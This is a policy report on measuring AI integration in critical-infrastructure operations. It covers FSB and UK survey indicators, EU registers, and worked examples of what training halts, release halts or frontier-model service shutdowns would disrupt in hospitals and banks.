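# Measuring AI integration into critical-infrastructure operations

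## What is measured and what a halt would switch off

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure quickly harms many people, such as electricity, hospitals and payments. The companies and public bodies that run these services use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks ranging from forecasting power demand for the next day to drafting doctors' notes. Financial, energy and health authorities are trying to find out where AI is used and what would go wrong if it stopped. The effects of a halt are much harder to determine. A regulator can learn from a questionnaire that most banks use AI and still not know whether any payments would fail without it.

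The unit counted is an integration, which is one use of one AI system in one operational task. A hospital that uses one model to score patients for infection risk and another to write up consultations has two integrations, which may have little in common except that both use AI.

Operators want this information because any supplier can have an outage. A newer reason is that some researchers, and the sponsors of some bills in the US Congress, want governments to halt work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The effect of such a halt on a hospital or a power grid would depend on which AI it stopped and what the operator did next.

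### Critical sectors and critical tasks

American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets whose incapacity would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. Federal policy sorts them into 16 sectors. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes how badly early attempts to list these assets went. The Department of Homeland Security's database grew from 160 key assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Officials later focused more on functions, meaning the things a country has to keep doing regardless of which assets do them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that coordinates this work, drew up a list of 55 such functions.

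Counting every AI system in a critical sector would repeat the petting-zoo mistake of 2006. A hospital belongs to a critical sector, for example, but its patients' lives do not depend on the software that reads number plates in the car park. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has described narrowing the focus further, to the particular systems whose loss would do the most harm. He also regards AI as something that critical infrastructure supports, not as critical infrastructure itself, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. That may be a reasonable way to decide which data centres and cables to guard, but it will not identify a hospital that has come to depend on one particular model.

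### Predictive AI and frontier models

Much of the AI in essential services is predictive AI, meaning models trained for one narrow output, such as a load forecast or a fraud score. A good example is the sepsis score sold by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, which needs no frontier model to train or run. The score is meant to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe the current version as an ensemble of gradient-boosted trees, which is a large set of small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it. Its inputs include age, laboratory values, vital signs and nurses' assessments. Epic fixed the design, and the hospital group Mass General Brigham trained its own copy on about 250,000 past patient visits.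 The model gives each adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

Frontier models are a kind of generative AI, which produces text, code or images. Training one may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of only a few can then run it (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). A large hospital could therefore afford the machines, but it usually doesn't have the model. The developer keeps the weights (the numbers set by training), and customers send requests over a network to the developer or a cloud company. Whoever controls that connection can end the service, and the hospital has no copy of the model to run instead.

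The distinction between the two is less clear in practice. Some operators rent predictive AI from a cloud company. Others download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it themselves. Power companies face the same mixture. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications*, a survey from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, covers everything from models fitted to labelled past examples to generative AI. A company that says "We use AI in grid operations" could mean any of these. Anyone assessing a halt has to ask what kind of model the operator uses and, separately, whose computers it runs on.

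### Three kinds of halt

People who speak of halting AI may mean any of three measures, and the effects on a working service are far apart.

| Measure | First day | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt: developers stop training more capable models | No service stops | Existing models have aged, and developers may have retired some |
| Release halt: developers stop releasing new models | No service stops, but planned upgrades do not arrive | Customers still run last year's models, while developers may hold better ones |
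| Service shutdown: developers or cloud companies switch off frontier models already in use | Every integration that calls a frontier model stops | Operators have found another system, gone back to manual work or given up the task |

The most detailed proposal for a training halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that favours a halt. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps in the whole run) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing AI. The draft also bars clusters of more than 16 top-end chips, worth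 about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Neither limit would affect a sepsis score made of decision trees, which takes far less computing to train.

A hospital would notice nothing on the first day of a training halt. It might get a better model some months later, if the developer had finished one before the halt and the rules allowed its release. A release halt would immediately rule out such an upgrade, although developers could keep training models for their own use.

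Ageing is slower and harder to predict. A model keeps its skills, but its training does not cover drugs that reach the market or software flaws that attackers find after the training ends. Suppliers also design their products expecting to replace the underlying models. Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* on Dragon Copilot, its note-writing assistant for clinicians, describes putting new models into service after side-by-side tests against the old ones. Developers retire old models largely because their chips are worth more running a successor. A training halt would weaken that motive by preventing new successors, so it might slow retirements while making each one more awkward for customers.

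Advocates of a training halt are not asking for existing services to be shut down. Barnett would prefer existing models to keep running because this lowers the cost of restraint. As a last resort, states that did not trust the monitoring of each other's chips might power the chips down and let rival inspectors verify this, which would end the economic benefit of running any model on them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) also considers leaders who act only after substantial harm. They would begin with an emergency response and might then have to restrict the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones. The halt that would disrupt services most is therefore also likely to come with the least warning.

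A halt that orders a data centre to power down would also shut down everything else running there, including any predictive AI that an operator has rented. Still, Barnett and colleagues expect many of the advantages of narrow AI to survive the regimes they describe, which seems right for a model on a hospital's own servers.

### Five questions, and one invented hospital

To get from "AI is in use here" to "this service would fail", someone has to put the same five questions to every integration:

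1. Does the operator use AI in this task?
2. Is the task critical, in the sense that an essential service suffers badly if the task fails?
3. Is the AI a frontier model, or does it call one?
4. What happens when the AI is off?
5. How long until someone comes to harm?

The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, uses the terms criticality, concentration and substitutability for parts of this.

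A hypothetical hospital uses three AI tools. It runs a sepsis score and an image-triage tool on its own servers and reaches a note-writing assistant over the network.

The sepsis score supports a critical task. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. The score is not a frontier model, so a service shutdown would leave it running. If it failed for some other reason, nurses and doctors would still look for sepsis, but without the early alert. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 patient encounters across four US health systems, with the alarm threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. In the cases it caught, the score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before clinicians ordered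 the first relevant test or antibiotic. Multiplying those hours by 4% would overstate the alert's benefit, because the score missed four in ten cases at that threshold, and only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a busy ward may not act on every alert.

The image-triage tool checks brain scans for signs of a stroke or a bleed and alerts a specialist. The US rule for such software, which FindLaw reproduces, requires a fallback. The tool may not remove any case from the radiologists' reading queue, and the ordinary standard of care "remains the default option for all cases". The hospital's tool is a narrow image model, so a shutdown of frontier AI would not affect it. The product category alone doesn't establish this, because the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, allows "machine learning, artificial intelligence or other image analysis algorithms". With the tool off,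 radiologists would still read every scan, as the regulator requires, but they may reach the urgent one later, and when the queue is long the delay can be enough to hurt people. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a 2026 review, reports that AI cut the time from scan to alerting the stroke team by 22 minutes in one group of patients. In another hospital deployment, the median time to detect bleeding in the skull fell from 512 minutes to 19.

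Of the three systems, only the note-writing assistant might be affected by a service shutdown. Suppose it works like Dragon Copilot, which records the conversation between clinician and patient, sends it to the cloud and returns a draft that the clinician must check. The hospital may not know whether the assistant relies on a frontier model. Microsoft mentions large language models (generative AI that produces text) and its Azure OpenAI service, but doesn't name a particular model. For the radiology version, it says it uses AI "both internal and through our partners". The hospital would have to ask which model is used, and ask again after the next upgrade in case it had changed.

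If the answer is yes, the assistant stops on the first day of a shutdown and clinicians type their own notes. Patients need accurate records, but a note that arrives an hour late rarely injures anyone. In this hospital, the shutdown removes the tool that is least dangerous to lose and leaves the two that matter in emergencies. The result could differ at another hospital, for instance if its image triage called a frontier model through a supplier.

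### Disruption and lost productivity

Losing the note-writing assistant would still lower productivity, meaning that the same service would carry on but take more staff time or money. This is different from operational disruption, where the service stops, becomes unsafe or falls behind what people need from it.

In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a 2026 study of simulated primary-care visits, documentation took up 36.3% of the visit when clinicians wrote by hand and 11.2% when they used an AI scribe. The visits were not significantly shorter with the scribe, so these percentages may overstate the effect of switching it off. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, pooled the two eligible studies of documentation time and also found no significant saving.

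The evidence that AI scribes relieve clinicians is better. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that burnout among 263 clinicians in six US health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Gong and colleagues also found less burnout, though in small groups of volunteers who were early adopters. These figures suggest that a shutdown would affect staff first, through more tiredness and evening paperwork, and that patients might not notice for some time.

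However, lost productivity can turn into disruption. If the hospital has used the time saved to book more patients into each clinic, or has let its typists go, it no longer has the spare capacity to return to handwritten notes without cancelling appointments, even though the tool hasn't changed. A manual fallback, a way for people to carry on the task without the AI, therefore means little unless the operator states the volume and quality of work it can sustain. Staff who could do the work by hand at last year's patient numbers may not be able to do so now.

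### Why the size of the dependence matters

Dependence on AI adds to the harm a halt would do. Barnett argues that as AI spreads through the economy and daily life, the visible harm from restraining it will grow, and governments may eventually find it politically hard to act even where continuing is more dangerous. Barnett considers this dependence difficult to reverse and sees no clear "points of no return" that would warn of it in time.

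It is also possible to overestimate the harm a halt would do. According to the Congressional Research Service, Allied planners in the Second World War had persistent trouble identifying the few industrial targets whose loss would cripple the enemy's economy, partly because the economies under attack adapted. Operators who lose a frontier model may likewise cope better than feared. But the war economies had months to reroute their supplies, and a hospital treating a stroke patient would have only minutes to adapt.

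## Choosing indicators and data sources

Authorities that want to know how operators would cope without AI have to start with the figures they can collect, most of which describe AI use. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) contains the fullest published method. The FSB wrote it for supervisors of banks, insurers and investment firms, but an energy regulator or a health ministry could apply most of it to power companies or hospitals.

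The method builds on a 2024 FSB report on how AI might weaken the financial system. Firms might rely on the same few suppliers, and their models might make the same trades at the same time. Attackers might find new vulnerabilities, and firms might trust models that none of their staff can explain. Reliance on suppliers matters most for a halt. Authorities also have the most practice monitoring it, because many already had rules on outsourcing when AI arrived.

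### What authorities collect

In early 2025 the FSB asked its members how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and from one international organisation. A large majority collected data on adoption, most often by surveying firms, and most of them let firms choose whether to take part. Over a third of the respondents with supervisory powers had some form of supervisory reporting on AI.

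Fewer than half of the FSB's respondents collected data every year, and none did so more often. That is infrequent for a technology spreading this quickly. About 20% of enterprises in the European Union used at least one AI technology in 2025, about 6.5 percentage points more than in 2024, according to Eurostat figures in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The share of users therefore grew by about half in a year, and an authority that surveys every second year could miss the whole change. Some of the gaps may have closed since the FSB collected its responses, because most respondents planned to expand their data collection.

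Counting AI uses has proved easier than judging how critical they are. For that, an authority has to know how the AI fits into a firm's operations and which suppliers, models and training data the whole sector shares. The FSB doubts that surveys alone can supply this information. A few authorities ask firms how many critical AI applications they have, who developed them and how material each one is, but the answers depend on the firms' own assessments. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, for instance, British firms rated about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material.

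A firm's own rating of how critical an AI service is can overlook harm to people outside the firm. The FSB calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair the firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal obligations. Because this definition is based on effects on the firm, a bank that pays most of a country's care workers as a small sideline could honestly rate an AI tool used there as immaterial to its business, even if 100,000 people could go unpaid when the tool stopped. Managers may also prefer a low rating because a high one usually brings more controls and more questions from the supervisor.

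### Direct and proxy indicators

The FSB sorts its indicators into direct and proxy ones. A direct indicator measures what the authority wants to know about. An example is an inventory of AI uses, broken down by activity (trading, lending, payments), type of AI and materiality. A proxy indicator is easier to obtain and tends to move with the thing of interest, such as the number of AI patents banks apply for or their spending on technology.

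Whether an indicator is direct depends on what it is used to measure. The share of banks that use AI measures adoption directly, but it is a poor proxy for dependence, because a bank can use AI throughout its operations without needing it for any of them. Some weaknesses have no direct measure. For example, the FSB could offer only proxies for the risk that many firms' models make the same trades at the same time, such as the number of firms that use the same pre-trained model.

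Patent counts can be a misleading proxy for AI integration. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications over ten years. The AI-related share of all their applications rose for most of the decade, then levelled off over the last three years. During those three years, firms took up generative AI that other companies had built, and a bank that rents a model has nothing to patent. The levelling off therefore does not show that banks' interest in AI had peaked. Because patents track invention, they are likely to miss rented AI, which is the kind a service shutdown would remove.

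Job adverts have a similar bias, since they show which firms want people who can build or run AI systems, and a hospital can subscribe to a note-writing assistant without hiring anyone. It might be more useful to track adverts for jobs that AI could replace. If hospitals stop advertising for medical typists, or banks for staff who review loan applications by hand, the manual fallback may be shrinking.

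### The FSB's indicators for reliance on suppliers

The FSB's most detailed set of indicators covers third-party AI, especially generative AI. The table below condenses the set and adds what we would still not know from each group of indicators if frontier models stopped.

| What the authority wants to know | Indicators the FSB suggests | What remains open in a service shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party links | Share of AI applications that third parties implement, that use pre-trained models or that run off the firm's premises; share of other bought-in software that relies on AI; notices of incidents at AI suppliers | Whether any of these applications does critical work |
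| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services; number of critical third-party applications; AI suppliers named in recovery plans or in banks' maps of their critical operations | How long the operation could carry on without the AI |
| Concentration | Number of AI services, and of critical ones, that depend on one supplier or on closely connected suppliers; suppliers' market shares; exposure to AI services from particular countries | Whether customers have anything to fall back on |
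| Substitutability | Cost and performance of widely used AI services; cost and time of switching; number of competing suppliers; number of firms using systems in which one company supplies several layers | Whether staff could do the work with no AI at all |
| Systemic importance | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use third-party AI; share of the sector's assets that such firms own | How much of the service would stop, and for whom |

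Several of these indicators would be useful for assessing a halt. The share of applications that run off-premises distinguishes systems that someone else can switch off from those on the firm's own machines. Exposure by country matters because governments would impose a halt through national law, so a European bank could lose a model because of a decision in Washington. The share of bought-in software that relies on AI indicates how common the least visible integrations are, where a vendor's ordinary-looking product calls a frontier model in the background.

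The indicators for substitutability are harder to carry over. The FSB had in mind the failure of one supplier, in which case a bank can switch to a competitor. In a service shutdown that covers all frontier models, the competitors' models would be unavailable too. A bank could then score very well on switching cost, switching time and choice of supplier, and still have nothing to switch to. A substitute would have to be an open-weight model on the bank's own machines (if the terms of the halt allow it), an older predictive model, or people.

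The list covers the cost and time of switching between AI services but has no indicator for whether staff could do the work without AI. The nearest thing elsewhere in the FSB report is a suggestion that authorities record how far firms automate decisions and where a human takes part. The FSB proposes this as a way of assessing model risk, and it does not show whether staff could take over if the AI failed. A clerk who approves an AI system's loan recommendations all day takes part in every decision but may never have assessed an application from scratch, and certainly not at the rate at which the recommendations now arrive.

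An authority could fill the gap by asking firms how many of yesterday's cases their staff could complete tomorrow without the AI, and for how many days they could keep that up. Firms that hadn't tried it would be guessing, but even a guess in cases per day would be more informative to a supervisor than a materiality rating. Few authorities seem to be asking this. The FSB found little evidence that authorities were assessing substitutability in depth, even in the narrower sense of whether a firm could find another supplier.

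### Why totals are not enough

Most of these indicators are shares or counts, which do not show how many applications fall into several categories at once. Suppose a bank reports 100 AI applications, of which 40 run off its premises, 30 use a pre-trained generative model and 20 support a critical operation. The supervisor wants to know how many meet all three descriptions, since those are the ones to worry about in a service shutdown, but these totals show only that the number is between 0 and 20.

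The same holds for any three shares *a*, *b* and *c*. Their overlap lies between max(0, *a* + *b* + *c* − 2) and min(*a*, *b*, *c*), and the totals alone cannot narrow that range. Multiplying the shares is right only if the three properties are unrelated. Here they are related, because generative models run off the premises more often than other AI does, and firms seem to have been slower to put them into critical work. The product, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 or about two applications in 100, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the overlap.

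Authorities can avoid the problem by collecting one row per integration, with the answers to all the questions in that row. The inventories that the FSB includes among its direct indicators would allow this if authorities kept the rows instead of asking only for totals. Rows take more work to collect, and the FSB also wants data collection to be representative, timely and not too burdensome for firms. An authority probably cannot meet all of these goals at once. For judging a halt, full rows from the 20 largest operators would be more useful than totals from 500.

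### How a definition changes an adoption rate

Even a figure as simple as the share of firms that use AI depends on choices that rarely appear in the headline. In a hypothetical country with 200 banks, ten large banks handle 80% of all payments in equal shares, and 190 small ones split the rest equally. All ten large banks and 90 of the small ones use some kind of machine learning, typically for fraud scoring. Eight of the large banks and 12 of the small ones also use generative AI.

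The central bank sends out a voluntary survey and 60 banks reply. They include all 20 banks that use generative AI, which are keen to talk about it, 34 that use only older models, and six that use no AI.

| Share of what? | Any machine learning | Generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 banks | 50% | 10% |
| The 60 banks that replied | 90% | 33% |
| All banks, weighted by the payments they handle | 89% | 65% |

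All six figures are correct and describe the same banks on the same day, but a newspaper could report that one bank in ten uses AI or that nine in ten do, depending on which figure it chose.

None of them gives the share of payments at risk. Suppose only one large bank, which handles 8% of the country's payments, has put generative AI into a step that all its payments must pass through. If its staff could process a quarter of those payments by hand, a shutdown of the AI service would stop 6% of the country's payments. That is lower than any number in the table, and no survey of adoption would have produced it.

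Survey respondents differ in how they define AI and how they classify models. Some authorities that answered the FSB use the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the EU's AI Act, others have their own, and a few have none. Some banks report a model they bought and then modified as third-party, while others report it as internal, so measured reliance on suppliers can change even when the systems stay the same.

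*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature for the European Central Bank (ECB), also found that results from the several surveys of AI use it drew on were not directly comparable, because the surveys differed in their definitions, populations and questions, according to EconoTimes. Trends within a single survey are therefore safer evidence than differences between surveys.

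### What each source can show

With a voluntary survey, an authority can ask about anything, including fallbacks, and can reach firms of every size. But the firms that answer may not resemble those that don't, as the invented central bank found. A shorter form may solve this problem. One authority told the FSB that its voluntary survey had a very high response rate because the questions were simple and firms with little to report could finish quickly. Other respondents wanted to cut their surveys to a few high-value questions and follow up with interviews.

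Compulsory reporting avoids self-selection and can provide data on individual firms, but it still depends on what each firm knows about its own systems. Financial supervisors also have trouble getting information from beyond the firm, because many AI developers are outside their legal authority, and surveys generally omit developers too.

That omission matters because a developer holds records that its customers lack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index of how people use them. According to EconoTimes's report on the ECB feature, automation made up 39% of task-oriented interactions on Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27% in January. This is evidence that people were handing over more of the work, but it doesn't show whether any of them worked in a control room or what they would have done without Claude. A supervisor with access to a developer's customer list could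 better identify the infrastructure operators using its models, although a hospital that uses a model through a software vendor would be listed under the vendor's name.

Supplier registers list the companies a firm has contracts with. They are good for spotting when many firms share one supplier, but they contain less information about suppliers further down the chain. A bank may know its cloud provider but not whose chips or models that provider relies on. The FSB notes that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract, so a register of contracts can miss them altogether. In a halt, the serious omission would be a frontier model behind a vendor's product, since an open-weight model that the bank has downloaded would probably keep running.

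Incident reports are the only source on this list that records actual failures. In 2025 the FSB published a common format for them, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), so that authorities in different countries can compare reports. Authorities find it hard to pick out the incidents that involve AI, because most collections cover technology failures of every kind. A supplier that has never had a serious outage leaves no record, which may reflect either reliability or luck.

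Statistical agencies' business surveys are frequent and cheap for supervisors to use. In the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, published every two weeks, firms report whether they use AI in producing goods or services and whether they plan to within six months. In 2025 it showed a sharp rise among lenders, which a yearly survey might have reported much later. However, its coverage of the largest financial firms is uneven, and its totals include thousands of small firms, which can hide what a few large ones are doing. An authority interested in critical services needs detailed data on the operators whose failure would hurt the most people.

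Other researchers count how often firms mention AI in annual reports, earnings calls and fund documents. A firm can mention AI without using it, so these counts may reflect fashion as much as use. Firms whose business model depends on AI also have a reason not to mention it.

Taken together, the sources favour starting from the service. Many banks already have maps of their critical operations and the systems each one needs. A supervisor can check these maps for systems that call a frontier model. This takes less work than listing every use of AI and then deciding which ones are critical, and it excludes non-critical uses such as a number-plate reader in the car park. It also suits the authorities the FSB interviewed, which preferred technology-neutral rules and, where possible, existing frameworks.

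### Legal registers

Some laws require developers or users to register certain AI systems, and these registers are another possible source of data. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act requires these systems to be registered at national level rather than in the EU-wide database that covers most other listed high-risk systems, so data for the whole Union would have to be compiled from the member states.

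The Act's concept of a safety component is a poor guide to what a halt would disrupt. Its preamble describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are "not necessary in order for the system to function", such as those that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. It also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. On that reading, the category might exclude a model precisely because a power company could not run the grid without it. Registration also doesn't show whether a product is used by one utility or 300, because the provider registers the product and not each use of it.

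The Act covers banks and hospitals under other headings. It lists AI systems that score individuals' credit or triage emergency patients as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud, which is among the uses most likely to be a step in processing payments.

Under the 2024 text, the duties for these high-risk systems start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Anyone using the registers should therefore check which date is in force before treating an empty register as a sign that nobody uses such AI.

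US federal agencies publish inventories of their own AI uses, with exceptions for defence and intelligence. An executive order of December 2020 began the practice. Each entry is a use, which is closer to an integration than anything in the European registers. The inventories exclude private banks, utilities and hospitals, so they cover critical infrastructure only where the federal government runs it, as in Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

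White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to label an AI use "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This test measures the harm a wrong answer could do. Having no answer can do much less harm if staff can take over the decision, or more if the AI's answers are usually right and nobody else has time to produce them.

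### The FSB and the ECB in 2026

In June 2026 the FSB published a consultation report with 12 sound practices for financial institutions adopting AI. Four cover organisation-wide governance, six cover the management of AI through development and use, and two cover cyber, technology and third-party risks. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), lists materiality assessment and human oversight among the topics.

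The Financial Stability Board (FSB) practices are not measurements, but they could improve the data indirectly, because supervisors' figures on criticality come from firms' own ratings and depend on the work firms put into them. However, the practices let firms choose their methods, and ratings from two equally careful banks can't be added together if the banks use different scales. The FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard. It also stated that it had not developed them to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help. Definitions were also unsettled, as the FSB (2026) asked those commenting on the draft whether its glossary was clear and in line with recent developments in AI.

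The final version came out on 15 October. A month later the FSB's members met in Basel and concluded that the arrival of advanced AI models had raised the risks to the financial system, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). They made AI a priority for 2027, alongside stablecoins, financial firms other than banks, and cross-border payments. Further work may cover operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep critical operations going through a disruption. In a note to its statement, the FSB added that countries use different terms for AI, including "super intelligence", so the problem with definitions now extends to the most advanced systems.

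In the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published the same week, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić warned that heavy reliance on a few outside providers was adding to the operational risk of firms and public authorities. Weistroffer called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

The FSB plans to publish its 2027 work programme early in the year, and its members discussed in Basel whether to revise its earlier work on AI. If they revise the 2025 indicators, adding an item on manual fallback would take little work, since supervisors could attach it to the maps of critical operations that many banks already keep.

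## Finance: surveys of use and registers of suppliers

Britain's financial regulators have surveyed firms' use of AI four times since 2019, enough to show how the figures change and how easily people can misread them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, covers the latest survey. The Bank runs the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. EU supervisors also use a register of technology contracts, in which banks must state how hard each important supplier would be to replace.

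### Who answered the British survey

The voluntary 2026 survey ran from 5 June to 31 July, according to the Bank of England's *PRA Regulatory Digest* (2026). It covered generative AI and agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) as well as older models. Any firm could take part, and the law firm Burges Salmon encouraged all of them to do so in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026). A total of 196 firms replied, according to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026). Of these, 105 completed the full version, which included the detailed questions on agents.

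DIGIT gives no response rate, but one would mean little because the invitation was open. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, most of them small, so the 196 that took part are well under 1% of the total but could still include most of the big banks. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole sector.

For the 2022 survey, the regulators sent the questionnaire to 168 firms and 71 answered, a response rate of 42%, according to the Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022). Among the firms the Bank approached, 70% replied, compared with 21% of those the FCA approached. The Bank's list contained the large banks, insurers and payment systems whose failure would hurt the most people, so for critical infrastructure the sample is better than the overall response rate suggests. No small start-ups replied. For the first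 edition, in 2019, the regulators approached almost 300 firms and received 106 responses.

| Round | Responses | Firms using AI | Share of AI that third parties supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 106 | 67%, including firms still developing it | 24% |
| 2022 | 71 | 58%, or 72% including firms still developing it | 17% |
| 2024 | 118 | 75% | 33% |
| 2026 | 196 | 86% | 39% |

The share of firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. The Bank's headline figure for 2022 was 72%, but that included firms not yet using AI, so comparing it with the 2024 figure can wrongly suggest that adoption had stalled. The regulators also warn against direct comparisons between rounds, because different firms answered and the questions changed.

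The third-party column has a similar weakness. Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026), like most accounts, starts the series in 2022, at 17%, which makes the rise look steeper than it does from 2019. The 17% is also uncertain, because the 2022 report gave the complementary figure, 83%, as the share of *respondents* developing their applications internally, while the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) treats the 17% as a share of AI *uses*. The increase since 2024 is better supported, but smaller.

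### What firms reported in 2026

The most quoted result is that 80% of firms have deployed AI agents but only 2% give them broad autonomy. Both percentages are based on the 105 firms that completed the full survey, or about 84 firms and two firms. Firms without agents had less reason to complete it. If none of the other 91 firms had agents, the share across all 196 would be 43%.

Most of these agents advise people. DIGIT reports that 80% of full-survey respondents used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. The two firms with broadly autonomous agents let them start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement. The Bank's 2024 report also gives 2% for full autonomy, but as a share of AI uses rather than firms, so the matching figures don't show that the level of autonomy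 has stayed the same.

Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported in 2026. In 2024, foundation models (large general-purpose models that firms adapt to many tasks) accounted for 17% of uses. The two categories aren't identical, and a foundation model that a bank trained only on card transactions would not be a frontier model. Still, the change is too large to be explained by the different categories alone, so a service shutdown would now affect many more of the sector's AI systems than it would have in 2024.

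Much of the growth has been in back offices. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of systems, up from around 22% in 2024, and no other business area had more than 11% (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The ten firms with the most systems reported 43% of the total, so the national percentages could change if one of them changed whether it counts an assistant used by 20 departments as one system or 20.

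Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight reports that 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of third-party systems, against 77% for systems developed in-house, and that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contract terms. A bank that knows so little about a product may not be able to say whether it calls a frontier model, which is one of the five questions on which any assessment of a halt depends. The answer may also change, because suppliers often alter their products at short notice, as members of a group of AI experts run by the Bank of England noted (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

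Three suppliers account for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. In 2024 the top three accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named. Firms had to name up to three providers each, so this was a share of mentions. A bank that ran one trivial tool on Amazon's cloud would have counted the same as a bank that ran its whole fraud department there. The 79% therefore shows that most firms deal with the same few companies, but it does not measure how much work would stop if one of them failed.

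Concentration among model suppliers would matter more than concentration among cloud companies if one developer withdrew its models. The top three model suppliers had 44% of mentions in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. DIGIT and Wraight give no newer figure.

None of these results shows whether a firm could keep operating without its AI. The Bank's 2024 report shows how many firms have an accountable executive, a data policy or a method for explaining a model's output, but it has no figures on exit plans or manual fallbacks. Neither DIGIT nor Wraight mentions a 2026 question about them. However, a November 2026 paper from the trade association techUK recommends contract terms that cover the withdrawal of AI models, according to Business Quarter. Many existing contracts presumably lack such terms.

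### From 16% to 53%

In 2024, firms rated 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material. In 2026, third parties supplied 53% of highly material systems. These figures can't be compared to measure growth in important third-party AI, because the first is a share of all third-party uses and the second is a share of all highly material systems.

To turn one into the other, an analyst needs two more figures, namely how much of all AI is highly material and how much of all AI comes from third parties:

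(third-party share of highly material systems × highly material share of all systems) ÷ third-party share of all systems = highly material share of third-party systems

For 2026 this gives 0.53 × 0.07 ÷ 0.39, or about 9.5%. The published inputs are rounded, so the true value could be from 8.6% to 10.4%. The same calculation for 2024 gives 17%, which agrees with the Bank's published 16%, allowing for rounding.

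| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all AI systems that firms rate highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Share of all AI systems that third parties supply | 33% | 39% |
| Share of highly material systems that third parties supply | 35% | 53% |
| Share of third-party systems that firms rate highly material | 16% | about 9.5% |

The last two rows are the fair comparisons. The share of highly material systems that come from third parties has risen, while the share of third-party systems that are highly material has fallen. Both can happen if firms have bought many minor tools and a few important ones.

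Numbers of systems would be more useful than shares, and they can be partly inferred. According to Wraight, firms reported more highly material systems in 2026 than in 2024, even though these systems' share of the total fell from 16% to 7%, so the total must have more than doubled. If third parties' share of highly material systems rose from 35% to 53%, the number of highly material third-party systems grew by at least half. But the number of firms answering grew by two-thirds, from 118 to 196, so that increase may come entirely from the larger sample.

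To settle the matter, the Bank would need to count third-party and internal systems separately in each round, and split each count by whether firms rate the systems highly material. The counts would have to come from firms that answered both rounds and used the same materiality scale. The Bank presumably has most of this data already in the individual returns. Counting the ten heaviest users separately would show whether the change was general or came from a few large banks.

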